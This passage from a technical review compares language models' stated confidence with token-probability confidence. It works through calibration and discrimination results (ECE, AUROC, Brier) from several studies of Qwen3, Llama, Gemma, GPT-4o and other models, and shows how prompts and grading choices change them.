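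| Qwen3 size | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, token | AUROC, number | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.275 → 0.248 | 0.711 → 0.663 | 0.546 → 0.579 | 0.501 → 0.526 | 0.575 → 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 0.374 → 0.399 | 0.539 → 0.499 | 0.435 → 0.539 | 0.538 → 0.584 | 0.560 → 0.616 |
| 4B | 0.526 → 0.529 | 0.403 → 0.370 | 0.324 → 0.418 | 0.643 → 0.691 | 0.573 → 0.654 |
| 8B | 0.556 → 0.587 | 0.359 → 0.320 | 0.310 → 0.363 | 0.660 → 0.712 | 0.565 → 0.572 |
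| 14B | 0.593 → 0.632 | 0.335 → 0.266 | 0.270 → 0.292 | 0.624 → 0.704 | 0.595 → 0.700 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.604 → 0.662 | 0.324 → 0.264 | 0.253 → 0.269 | 0.637 → 0.733 | 0.558 → 0.733 |

The stated number's ECE and AUROC both improved at every size. The token score's ECE worsened at every size even though accuracy rose at five of the six, so the scores must have risen by more than accuracy did. This fits the premise, but the improvement in the token score's AUROC at five sizes doesn't. The hedging score's ECE improved at four sizes and its AUROC at five.

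These pairs also come closer to the 2023 claim than anything else in the study. In all six base models, the token score had a lower ECE than the stated number. After post-training, the stated number had the lower ECE at every size except 0.6B, though by only 0.005 at 30B-A3B. But the token score covers the whole reply, so the change may reflect more predictable prose and formatting as much as changes in the model's confidence in its answers.

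Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model thinks at length before it replies, lowered ECE much further. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 84.0%, and the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.320 to 0.073. Tao and colleagues say that reasoning improves the scores without needing higher accuracy, but the accuracy gain of 25 percentage points is enough to account for this drop in ECE, since a model that stated the same high confidence in both modes would have improved by as much.

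Discrimination did improve, especially for the token score. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.572 to 0.785 for the token score and from 0.712 to 0.764 for the stated number. In reasoning mode, the token score had the higher AUROC at six of the eight sizes tested. Reasoning length may explain some of this. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines methods that discard reasoning chains with low token confidence and finds that much of what they detect is length, because shorter chains are more often correct. If the same holds for Qwen3, token count alone might provide some of the same discrimination.

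Models' confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better on reasoning subjects than on subjects that mostly test knowledge. Tao and colleagues counted mathematics, physics, biology and health as reasoning subjects, and law, history, philosophy and psychology as knowledge subjects. Average AUROC for the hedging score was over 10% higher on the reasoning subjects, and they report the same pattern for the other two scores. These results don't suggest that stated confidence fails when a question calls for reasoning.

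### Asking again

Sampled frequency has done much better on reasoning problems than in the 2023 comparisons, where stated numbers usually beat it on raw ECE. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, sampled 40 answers per question on nine sets of maths, planning and other reasoning problems, and used the most common answer's share of the samples as its confidence. Averaged over the sets and five styles of prompt, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.119 for this share, 0.154 for a likelihood phrase and 0.181 for a stated percentage. For GPT-3.5-turbo the scores were 0.221, 0.271 and 0.273, so both forms of stated confidence did worse than a constant 0.5, which would score 0.25.

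Lyu and colleagues directly compared stated and token confidence only for Codex, an OpenAI model without RLHF, so their comparison doesn't test the 2023 claim. Codex's token score, again a geometric mean over the whole output, had a Brier score of 0.209, compared with 0.249 for the stated percentage and 0.151 for agreement between samples. They also found that three to five samples were enough for a notable improvement.

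Tao and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same idea on Qwen3. They sampled ten more replies to each question and counted how many agreed with the original answer. For Qwen3-32B, this agreement had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.228 and 0.689 for the stated confidence and 0.149 and 0.688 for the token score. For Qwen3-4B, the gain over the stated confidence was smaller, with an ECE of 0.258 against 0.370 and an AUROC of 0.735 against 0.691.

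### Long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues compared four methods of scoring confidence on much longer answers. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models to questions in science and mathematics. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The reasoning models averaged 4,194 on GPQA. The researchers applied all four methods to the same stored responses, so differences between the answers couldn't favor one method.

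| Score | How the researchers computed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model states a probability after seeing its response | A few high values dominate, with no visible relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its response | Often close to 1, with no meaningful relation to accuracy |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Product of token confidences, after a second model sorts likely alternative tokens by whether they contradict the text | Close to 0 for long answers, whether right or wrong |
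| Answer consistency | Share of ten responses that reach the same conclusion | Rises with accuracy across models and question sets |

Claim-conditioned probability is a product of probabilities, so it shrinks as answers get longer. The method is meant to ignore uncertainty about wording, but the researchers found that function words still diluted the score and that a single error by the second model could ruin it.

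Verbalized confidence did worse in Müller and colleagues' study than in Tao and colleagues' study, where the stated confidence of most strong models had an AUROC above 0.7. One reason may be that Müller and colleagues sort responses into bins by confidence and correlate the bins' confidence with their accuracy, giving every occupied bin the same weight. When a model states 0.9 or more almost every time, the other bins contain few responses, so their accuracy is mostly noise. The reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly gpt-oss on GPQA and on SciBench, a set of university-level calculation problems.

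Müller and colleagues attribute the failure of P(True) to instruction tuning, which they find often pushes nearly all the probability onto one option. They argue that temperature scaling can't help because the scores no longer indicate which answers are right. The medical results suggest that this isn't true of some models, since GPT-4o's letter probabilities were mostly very close to 1 but still ranked its answers well. A calibration plot with wide bins puts all those values in one bin, so it can't show whether the higher ones are more often right. Müller and colleagues also computed AUROC but chose not to judge the methods by it.

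Their version of answer consistency avoids the upward bias of the 2023 baseline because they scored every response, including those in the minority. But on the multiple-choice sets, the model judged each of the four options as correct or incorrect. A model that always answered "incorrect" would be right 75% of the time, so these results are hard to compare with those of studies in which the model picks one option.

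Answer consistency also takes a lot of computation. Ten responses from a reasoning model on GPQA take about 42,000 tokens for each option. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) tries to make such comparisons fairer by giving both methods the same amount of computation. The model either answers several times or reasons until it reaches the limit and then states its confidence. According to the paper's title, reasoning helps surface signals of confidence, but the paper also tries to explain why stated confidence performs worse than semantic entropy.

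Agreement between repeated samples doesn't always have a lower ECE than stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and maths problems. Stated confidence had the lower ECE because it clustered near the models' overall accuracy, as a constant would. Agreement had about twice the resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, so it was more useful for deciding which answers to check. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. It found that none was always best, though methods that combine several signals usually did well.

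Repetition also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, though Müller and colleagues saw no sign that this happened systematically on their questions.

### Answers that make many claims

Each long response in these studies led to one conclusion that the researchers could check. One score is not enough for texts that make many claims, such as biographies. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore split long answers into single claims and measure calibration on each.

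Tian and colleagues had suggested something similar, but it is hard to do with scientific answers. When Müller and colleagues tried to extract claims from their answers, they often got tens or even hundreds of trivial or irrelevant ones, and a language model would have had to check each one separately. They dropped the approach as too expensive.

Grading the claims is also difficult because errors in the labels can look like errors in the confidence scores. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces a benchmark of six computer-generated tasks, each with a single correct long answer, so that a program can check every part of a response exactly. However, these tasks are artificial, and a score that works on them may not work on a biography, where a claim can be correctly worded in many ways.

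## Open-weight chat models tested in 2026

Anyone can download an open-weight model and read all its token probabilities. Four studies from 2026 compared stated confidence with real token probabilities in such models, and one of them also tested GPT-4o. Most of their questions listed the possible answers. The main results favor the token probabilities, but some of them depend on which answers the researchers scored or which score they recalibrated.

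### Six models before and after tuning

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU. They ran each base model, then its instruction-tuned version with and without the chat template, the fixed layout that marks user and assistant text. In the first experiment, they measured the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after "Answer:".

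Tuning raised the ECE of these letter probabilities in all six models, from an average of 0.062 to 0.193 without the chat template and 0.220 with it. The template therefore accounted for only a little of the average increase. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.118 without the template and 0.167 with it. Calibration got worse even though accuracy rose by about five percentage points on average.

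The sample was probably small. Fifteen of the 18 published accuracies are multiples of 1/285, and five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects would make 285. With that many questions, accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.027, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked the model how confident it was, from 0% to 100%. They computed the probability of every whole percentage, corrected it for how likely the model was to produce that percentage when given no question, and picked the percentage with the highest score. The model did not write its answer freely, so it might give a different number in a chat.

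The table gives ECE for both experiments, with the chat template for the tuned models. The paper reports letter probabilities and stated percentages in separate tables, and this report makes the comparison between them.

| Model | Letter probability, base | Letter probability, tuned | P(True), tuned | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
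| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.214 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.655 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.318 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

The stated percentage has a much higher ECE than the letter probability in all six tuned models. Tuning also made the stated percentage worse every time, whereas Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved Qwen3's stated confidence. However, they asked each model about the answer it had chosen, while here three of the four answers in every question were wrong by design.

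### What happens when a model rates all four options

One option in four is correct, so a well-calibrated score has to average 0.25 over the options. Letter probabilities do this automatically. The model divides a total of 1 between A, B, C and D, which makes the average 0.25 even if the model knows nothing about the subject. Stated percentages have no fixed total. A model can say 80% for A and then 80% again for B, C and D. All its confidences then fall into one bin, where a quarter of the options are correct:

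ECE = | 0.25 − 0.80 | = 0.55

Averaged over the six tuned models, the confidences in the four options of a question added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for them.

The Brier scores show that the stated percentages distinguished little between options. A model that gives every option the same confidence c has a Brier score of (c − 0.25)² + 0.1875. For Llama 3.1 8B, a constant confidence of 0.763 would produce the published ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.451, compared with the published 0.450. Four of the other models also scored within about 0.01 of what a constant confidence with the same ECE would produce. Only Llama 3.1 70B did clearly better, with a Brier score of 0.250 against 0.359 for the constant.

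The letter probabilities raise a separate problem. The paper describes both experiments as scoring all four options, but the published values don't fit that description. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one letter and is right with frequency a. The chosen letter has a gap of 1 − a, and each of the other three has a gap of (1 − a)/3, so

ECE = (1/4)(1 − a) + (3/4)(1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

Gemma 3 4B was right 58.1% of the time, which would give an ECE of 0.21 if all four options counted. Its published ECE is 0.421, almost exactly its error rate, which is what we would expect if only the chosen letter counted. Its published Brier score is 0.416, but a Brier score over four options could not exceed about 0.32 at that accuracy. The letter-probability results therefore probably cover only the chosen answer. If so, overconfidence could raise this model's letter-probability ECE to only about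 0.42, while the ECE of its stated percentages could reach 0.75.

P(True) gives a fairer comparison because the researchers also measured it separately for each option, and its values need not add up to 1. It had a lower ECE than the stated percentage in all six tuned models, by 0.06 to 0.48. In 2023, by contrast, the sampled version of P(True) did worse than gpt-3.5-turbo's plain one-stage number. Even so, only Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) had a better Brier score (0.1825) than a constant 25% would get (0.1875).

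Neither comparison tests the 2023 claim directly, since Tian and colleagues asked how sure a model was of an answer it had actually given.

### The same answer from the model or from the user

In their second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed the same option either in the assistant's earlier message or in the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence in that option. The model had not necessarily chosen the option in either case.

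On MMLU, all six models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own. The average increase was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for the stated percentage and 0.268 for a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. The researchers call this an ownership bias. They point out that if sycophancy were the main cause, the models would have been more confident in the user's answers.

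The effect also appeared when questions had no listed answer options. Stated confidence was higher by an average of 0.101 on GSM8K's maths problems, 0.080 on TruthfulQA and 0.165 on an open-ended version of MMLU. On MMLU, the stated confidence of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, also rose by 0.112, and its ECE rose by 0.087.

However, the two prompts differed in wording as well as in who gave the answer. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and their opening instructions also differed. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the position of the answer and how much from the wording.

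On MMLU, any prompt that lowers confidence is likely to lower ECE, because three-quarters of the options are wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, moving the answer to the user's message lowered the stated percentage's ECE from 0.513 to 0.437, but the new Brier score, 0.379, is again what a constant confidence with the same ECE would get. For Qwen3 4B's likelihood phrases, the Brier score fell from 0.476 to 0.060, far below the 0.1875 that a constant 25% would get, so the phrases must have become much better at separating right options from wrong ones.

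Asking a model about its answer as if someone else had given it is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. Whether this also helps to find mistakes seems to depend on the model and on how it expresses confidence.

### Confidence in the answer the model chose

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared verbalized confidence with token probability for the same chosen answer. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They converted the likelihoods of the listed answers into probabilities that add up to 1, took the most likely answer as the model's choice, and used its probability as the token confidence. In a second prompt, they showed the model this answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. The table gives the expected calibration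 error (ECE) before and after tuning.

| Model and questions | Token confidence | Stated number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.016 → 0.127 | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.108 → 0.119 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.051 → 0.152 | 0.249 → 0.276 |
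| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.077 → 0.115 | 0.240 → 0.159 |

Tuning made token confidence less well calibrated in all nine cases and verbalized confidence better calibrated in six. The gap between them narrowed in eight cases, which is consistent with Tian and colleagues' argument. But after tuning, token confidence still had the lower ECE in eight cases and tied in the ninth.

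The tie deserves little weight because the tuned Llama model's ECE of 0.085 on ARC-Easy is about what it would have been if the model had given 90% for every question. Its stated confidence averaged 90%, and its accuracy was 82%.

Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was underconfident. On CommonsenseQA, the tuned model's stated confidence averaged only 39%, while it answered 82.5% of questions correctly. Small models' stated confidence isn't always too high, so a rule such as subtracting ten points from it would make this model's calibration worse.

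### Small models on easy and hard questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, focused their confidence tests on five instruction-tuned models with 3.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models classified the sentiment of short texts (SST-2) and the topics of news stories (AG News), judged whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and answered science questions (ARC-Challenge) and ten-option questions (MMLU-Pro). The researchers used 500 examples from each dataset and five versions of each prompt.

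Token confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels, measured at the first token of the answer. Stated confidence is a decimal between 0 and 1 that the model gave in response to a follow-up prompt. The results below are for MMLU-Pro. The last column, which is not from the paper, adds the ECE of the stated confidence to the model's accuracy. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

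| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, stated | Implied average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.98 |

Stated confidence had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than token probabilities in every model, by 0.286 to 0.582. This held when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

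The result does not hold on the easier questions. On the other four sets, the two ECEs were usually close or the stated confidence had the lower one, though individual differences ranged from about −0.32 to +0.30. A model that states roughly the same high confidence everywhere would produce this pattern. Qwen-2.5-7B answered about 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly with the prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. If it stated 0.93 there too, its ECE would be about 0.03, compared with 0.67 on MMLU-Pro.

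Some replies contained no usable number. With one plain version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in 0.2% of its replies on SST-2, 0.6% on AG News and 4.6% on MNLI. Karmakar and Chatterjee left a result out of the stated-confidence averages if fewer than 80% of the replies had a readable number. Most of Mistral-7B's results with three other prompts met this threshold, while Phi-4-mini fell below it once, at 75.6% on MMLU-Pro. Because of these exclusions, the MMLU-Pro values rest on only two or three prompts per model. If a model leaves out the number more often when it is unsure, the remaining replies won't represent all its answers. Token confidence avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to follow a second instruction.

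Token confidence also depends on how researchers calculate it. Using the label's raw probability, rather than normalizing it over the valid labels, changed ECE by an average of 0.149 across models, datasets and prompts. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on SST-2 with a prompt that changed the output format, ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the normalized one. The raw probability falls whenever the model gives probability to tokens that aren't labels, such as spaces or punctuation, even if it strongly prefers one label to the others. A change of 0.149 could reverse many comparisons on the easier datasets. Papers often report both versions simply as ECE.

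### One score recalibrated and the other left raw

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token confidence. This is not a like-for-like comparison, because they applied temperature scaling to the token scores and used the stated scores raw.

The Google DeepMind study tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models: Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 80 billion. The models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions that the researchers had converted to multiple choice, using a smaller Gemma model to write the wrong options. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase came with a range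 of probabilities, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and the researchers used the midpoint.

The temperatures were high because the token probabilities were extreme. The fitted temperature for GPT-4o was 4.1. On a question with four options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.57 if the other three options share the rest equally. The researchers fitted the temperature on another 1,000 labelled questions, so the token score's low ECE is partly due to labelled answers that were not used to adjust the stated score.

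A supplementary table also gives token confidence before scaling and stated confidence after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression uses labelled answers to replace each phrase with a fitted accuracy, and it never gives a more confident phrase a lower value than a less confident one.

| Model | ECE, token, raw | ECE, stated, raw | ECE, token, recalibrated | ECE, stated, recalibrated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
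|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.257 | 0.266 | 0.037 | 0.001 | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.388 | 0.241 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.032 | 0.681 | 0.559 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.290 | 0.187 | 0.079 | 0.005 | 0.703 | 0.604 |

Without any recalibration, stated confidence had the lower ECE in the three open-weight models, and the two scores were nearly equal in GPT-4o. This matches the 2023 ordering, now measured with real token probabilities. When both are recalibrated, stated confidence has the lower ECE in all four models. Token confidence has the lower ECE in all four only when it alone is recalibrated.

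But the recalibrated ECEs are not a reason to prefer stated confidence. Isotonic regression can fit a separate value for each phrase, while temperature scaling fits only one parameter for the whole set. If the phrases barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, isotonic regression will map nearly all of them to the model's overall accuracy, which gives an ECE near zero. GPT-4o's phrases, for example, had a recalibrated ECE of 0.001 but an AUROC of 0.546, close to chance.

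Token confidence had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in all four models, by 0.10 to 0.20. Isotonic regression can't improve how well the phrases rank the answers, so more labelled data wouldn't close this gap. (The main text gives a higher token AUROC for GPT-4o, 0.90, alongside the temperature-fitting results, and doesn't explain the difference.) Token confidence is therefore the better choice on these questions when labelled data is available. Without labelled data, stated confidence was usually closer to the right level but was little help in deciding which answers to check.

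Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B and got the opposite result on raw ECE, with 0.245 for its letter probabilities and 0.677 for its stated percentages. Kumaran and colleagues used harder questions and confidence phrases with printed ranges, and had the model rate only the answer it had chosen. Any of these differences could have changed which method had the lower ECE. The last one certainly lowered the ECE of the stated confidence, because the model no longer had to rate three wrong options for every right one.

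Kumaran and colleagues also let the models decline to answer. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after controlling for scaled token confidence and question difficulty. Low stated confidence therefore predicted whether a model would decline better than its weak link with correctness would suggest.

### How these models differ from those of 2023

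Most of the models in these four studies are much smaller than Llama-2-70B-Chat, the open-weight model in the 2023 experiment, and size seems to affect token probabilities and stated confidence differently. In all three families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the larger tuned model had better calibrated letter probabilities. The larger model's stated percentages were better calibrated in Llama 3.1, slightly better in Gemma 3 and slightly worse in Qwen3. But small size can't fully explain why stated confidence performed poorly, since its AUROC was also low in GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

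None of the four studies separates RLHF from the other steps of post-training. The researchers treat their models as instruction-tuned and compare them, if at all, with the base versions. The studies therefore can't show whether RLHF in particular worsens the calibration of token probabilities or helps a model state its confidence.

None of them tested both scores on a closed model released in 2026 either. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. For GPT-5.2, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published only the differences between the two prompts, not the ECE of either score.

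Token probabilities have also become harder to get. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-5.4 returns them only in some configurations, and for at most five tokens per step. That would usually be enough for a question with four options. Google stopped providing token probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never provided them for Claude.

For many closed models, outsiders can measure stated confidence but not token confidence. The results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that newer closed models are better at stating their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.086, and both had a Brier score of 0.103. If each model had always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy, their Brier scores would have been 0.182 and 0.143, respectively, so their stated confidence helped distinguish right answers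 from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation, had an ECE of 0.344 and a Brier score of 0.367, which is worse than it would have scored by always stating 0.5.

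## The same answers scored under different prompts

Studies that disagree about stated and token confidence usually differ in several ways at once, including the models, the questions and the answers that each score refers to. Kim and Kang kept the model, answer, stated confidence and grade the same and varied only the scoring context, the text that precedes an answer when researchers read its token confidence. Changing this context reversed which score did better in eight of 20 comparisons on ECE and in eight of 20 on AUROC.

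### One answer in three contexts

The researchers tested five instruction-tuned open-weight models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B. The questions came from the three datasets used in 2023 (TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA) and from four MMLU subjects. The main experiment left out the answer options from SciQ and MMLU, which are multiple-choice datasets. Pairing each model with each dataset gave 20 settings and about 19,600 usable answers.

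Each model first answered every question under the plain one-stage prompt from 2023, which asks for a short answer after "Guess:" and a number from 0.0 to 1.0 after "Probability:". The researchers kept the answer and the number. They then fed the same answer back to the model one token at a time and read the probability of each token in three contexts:

- In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts directly with the answer.
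- In the "Answer:" slot, the user's message is the question alone, and the reply starts with "Answer:" and then the answer.
- In the "Guess:" slot, the user's message is the full confidence prompt, and the answer follows "Guess:", as it did when the model first wrote it.

The token score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table gives averages over the 20 settings. The mean stated confidence is an estimate from the paper's separate averages for right and wrong answers.

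| Score | Mean value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | about 0.85 | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare context | 0.15 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" slot | 0.19 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, "Guess:" slot | 0.73 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

For each setting, Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of the token score from the ECE of the stated confidence. Moving from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot changed this gap by 0.287 on average. The average size of the gap in the bare context was 0.304, so the prompt mattered almost as much as the choice between the two kinds of confidence. For AUROC, the prompt mattered more than that choice, since the gap changed by 0.189 on average and its average size was 0.145.

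To allow for chance, the researchers resampled the answers 10,000 times and computed a 95% interval for each gap. They counted a reversal as fully supported only if the intervals in the two contexts lay on opposite sides of zero. Eight settings met this standard on ECE and eight on AUROC. In another five settings, the AUROC ranking of the two scores reversed, but the intervals were too wide to confirm the reversal.

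The token score ranked answers better in the "Guess:" slot than in the bare context in every setting, so each AUROC reversal changed the better-ranking measure from stated confidence to the token score.

### Why the lower ECE can switch sides

The average ECE of the token score hardly differs between contexts, even though the typical change is 0.287. An example with constant scores shows how both can be true. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.85 for every answer, and every answer has a token score of 0.15 in the bare context and 0.73 in the confidence prompt. Each ECE is then the distance between the constant score and the model's accuracy.

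| Accuracy | ECE, stated 0.85 | ECE, token 0.15 (bare) | ECE, token 0.73 (confidence prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

At 70% accuracy, stated confidence is much better calibrated than token probabilities in the bare context, but worse calibrated in the confidence prompt. It is worse in both contexts at 40% accuracy and better in both at 90%. With these constants, which measure is better calibrated depends on the context whenever accuracy is between 50% and 79%.

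Changing the context also raises the token score, which improves calibration on easy questions and worsens it on hard ones. When accuracy is 70%, the higher score is closer to the actual accuracy, and the token ECE falls by 0.52. When accuracy is 40%, the same rise makes the score overconfident, and the ECE increases by 0.08. At 44% accuracy, the ECE doesn't change. The paper's averages imply that the models answered about 42% of the questions correctly, so increases and decreases in different settings could largely cancel out.

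Real scores vary from answer to answer, but the constants come close to the published averages. At 42% accuracy, they would give an ECE of 0.43 for stated confidence and 0.31 for the token score in the confidence prompt, compared with the published 0.433 and 0.308.

The rule for grading answers affects the comparison in the same way. The main rule is lenient and accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it. Kim and Kang also tried exact match, which requires the same words but ignores capitals and punctuation. They left out TruthfulQA because almost no answers there matched exactly. On the other 15 settings, exact match lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%.

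Exact-match grading lowers accuracy by 0.106, which raises the calibration error of an overconfident score by 0.106 and lowers that of an underconfident score by the same amount. It should therefore change the gap between the two scores' errors by about 0.21 in the bare context, where stated confidence is too high and the token score is usually too low. It should not change the gap in the confidence prompt, where both are too high. The actual changes were 0.181 in the bare context and 0.005 in the confidence prompt. Exact match also reduced the number of ECE reversals from eight to five, including reversals that the intervals did not support. The three that disappeared were all on SciQ.

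Even the lenient rule probably rejects some correct answers, because it doesn't match paraphrases that use different words. Tian and colleagues used a language model as the grader, which would accept more of these answers. The average ECE of 0.433 for stated confidence may therefore be somewhat too high, particularly on TruthfulQA.

### Why the ranking changes too

A constant score always has an AUROC of 0.5, so the illustration can't explain the AUROC results. A change that raises all the token scores but keeps them in the same order can't explain them either, so the scores must rank the answers differently in the two contexts.

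A likely reason is that a short answer competes for probability with all the other ways of replying. Holtzman, West and colleagues showed in *Surface Form Competition* (2021), using GPT-2 and GPT-3, that this competition can keep the best answer from being the most probable string. Chat models also tend to reply in full sentences. If a model would normally begin with "The first president was", the short reply "George Washington" has a low probability no matter how confident the model is about the name.

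The size of this penalty varies from question to question, and that can change the order. Take two questions with one-token answers (the figures are invented). On the first, the model would give the right answer in 95% of its short replies, but only 10% of its replies are short. On the second, it would give a particular wrong answer in 40% of its short replies, and half its replies are short. The token scores in the bare context are

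right answer: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

wrong answer: 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20

The wrong answer ranks higher. If an instruction to answer briefly makes 95% of the replies to both questions short, the right answer scores 0.90 and the wrong one 0.38, which reverses the ranking.

Answer length adds to the problem when the score is a geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose the first token of a short reply has a probability of 0.05, because the model is more likely to start a full sentence, and each later token has a probability of 0.95. A one-token answer then scores 0.05, but a four-token answer scores 0.46. If the first token's probability rises to 0.60, the scores are much closer, at 0.60 and 0.85. In the bare context, longer answers can therefore outrank shorter ones for reasons unrelated to correctness.

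Kim and Kang added the elements of the confidence prompt one at a time to find which part was responsible. They scored the same answers under four prompts: the question alone, the question with an instruction to give only the best guess as briefly as possible, the confidence prompt with every mention of probability removed, and the full confidence prompt. Under each prompt, they scored the answers after both "Answer:" and "Guess:".

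| User's message | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean token score after "Answer:" | Mean token score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short answer | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

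The instruction to answer briefly made the largest difference, raising AUROC by 0.173 after "Answer:" and 0.109 after "Guess:". AUROC rose in all five models, by between 0.060 (Mistral 7B) and 0.225 (Qwen2.5 7B). The instruction also roughly tripled the mean token score in one column and more than doubled it in the other, as expected if most of the probability had previously gone to longer replies.

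Asking for a probability had little effect on the ranking. It lowered AUROC by 0.002 after "Guess:" and by 0.033 after "Answer:". But it raised the token scores in the "Guess:" column, which changed the ECE gap by 0.060 on average.

The request for confidence also had little influence in a study of tasks with fixed answer options. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the request on eight such tasks, including judging grammar and recognizing paraphrases, and found no significant change in any metric they tested for instruction-tuned models.

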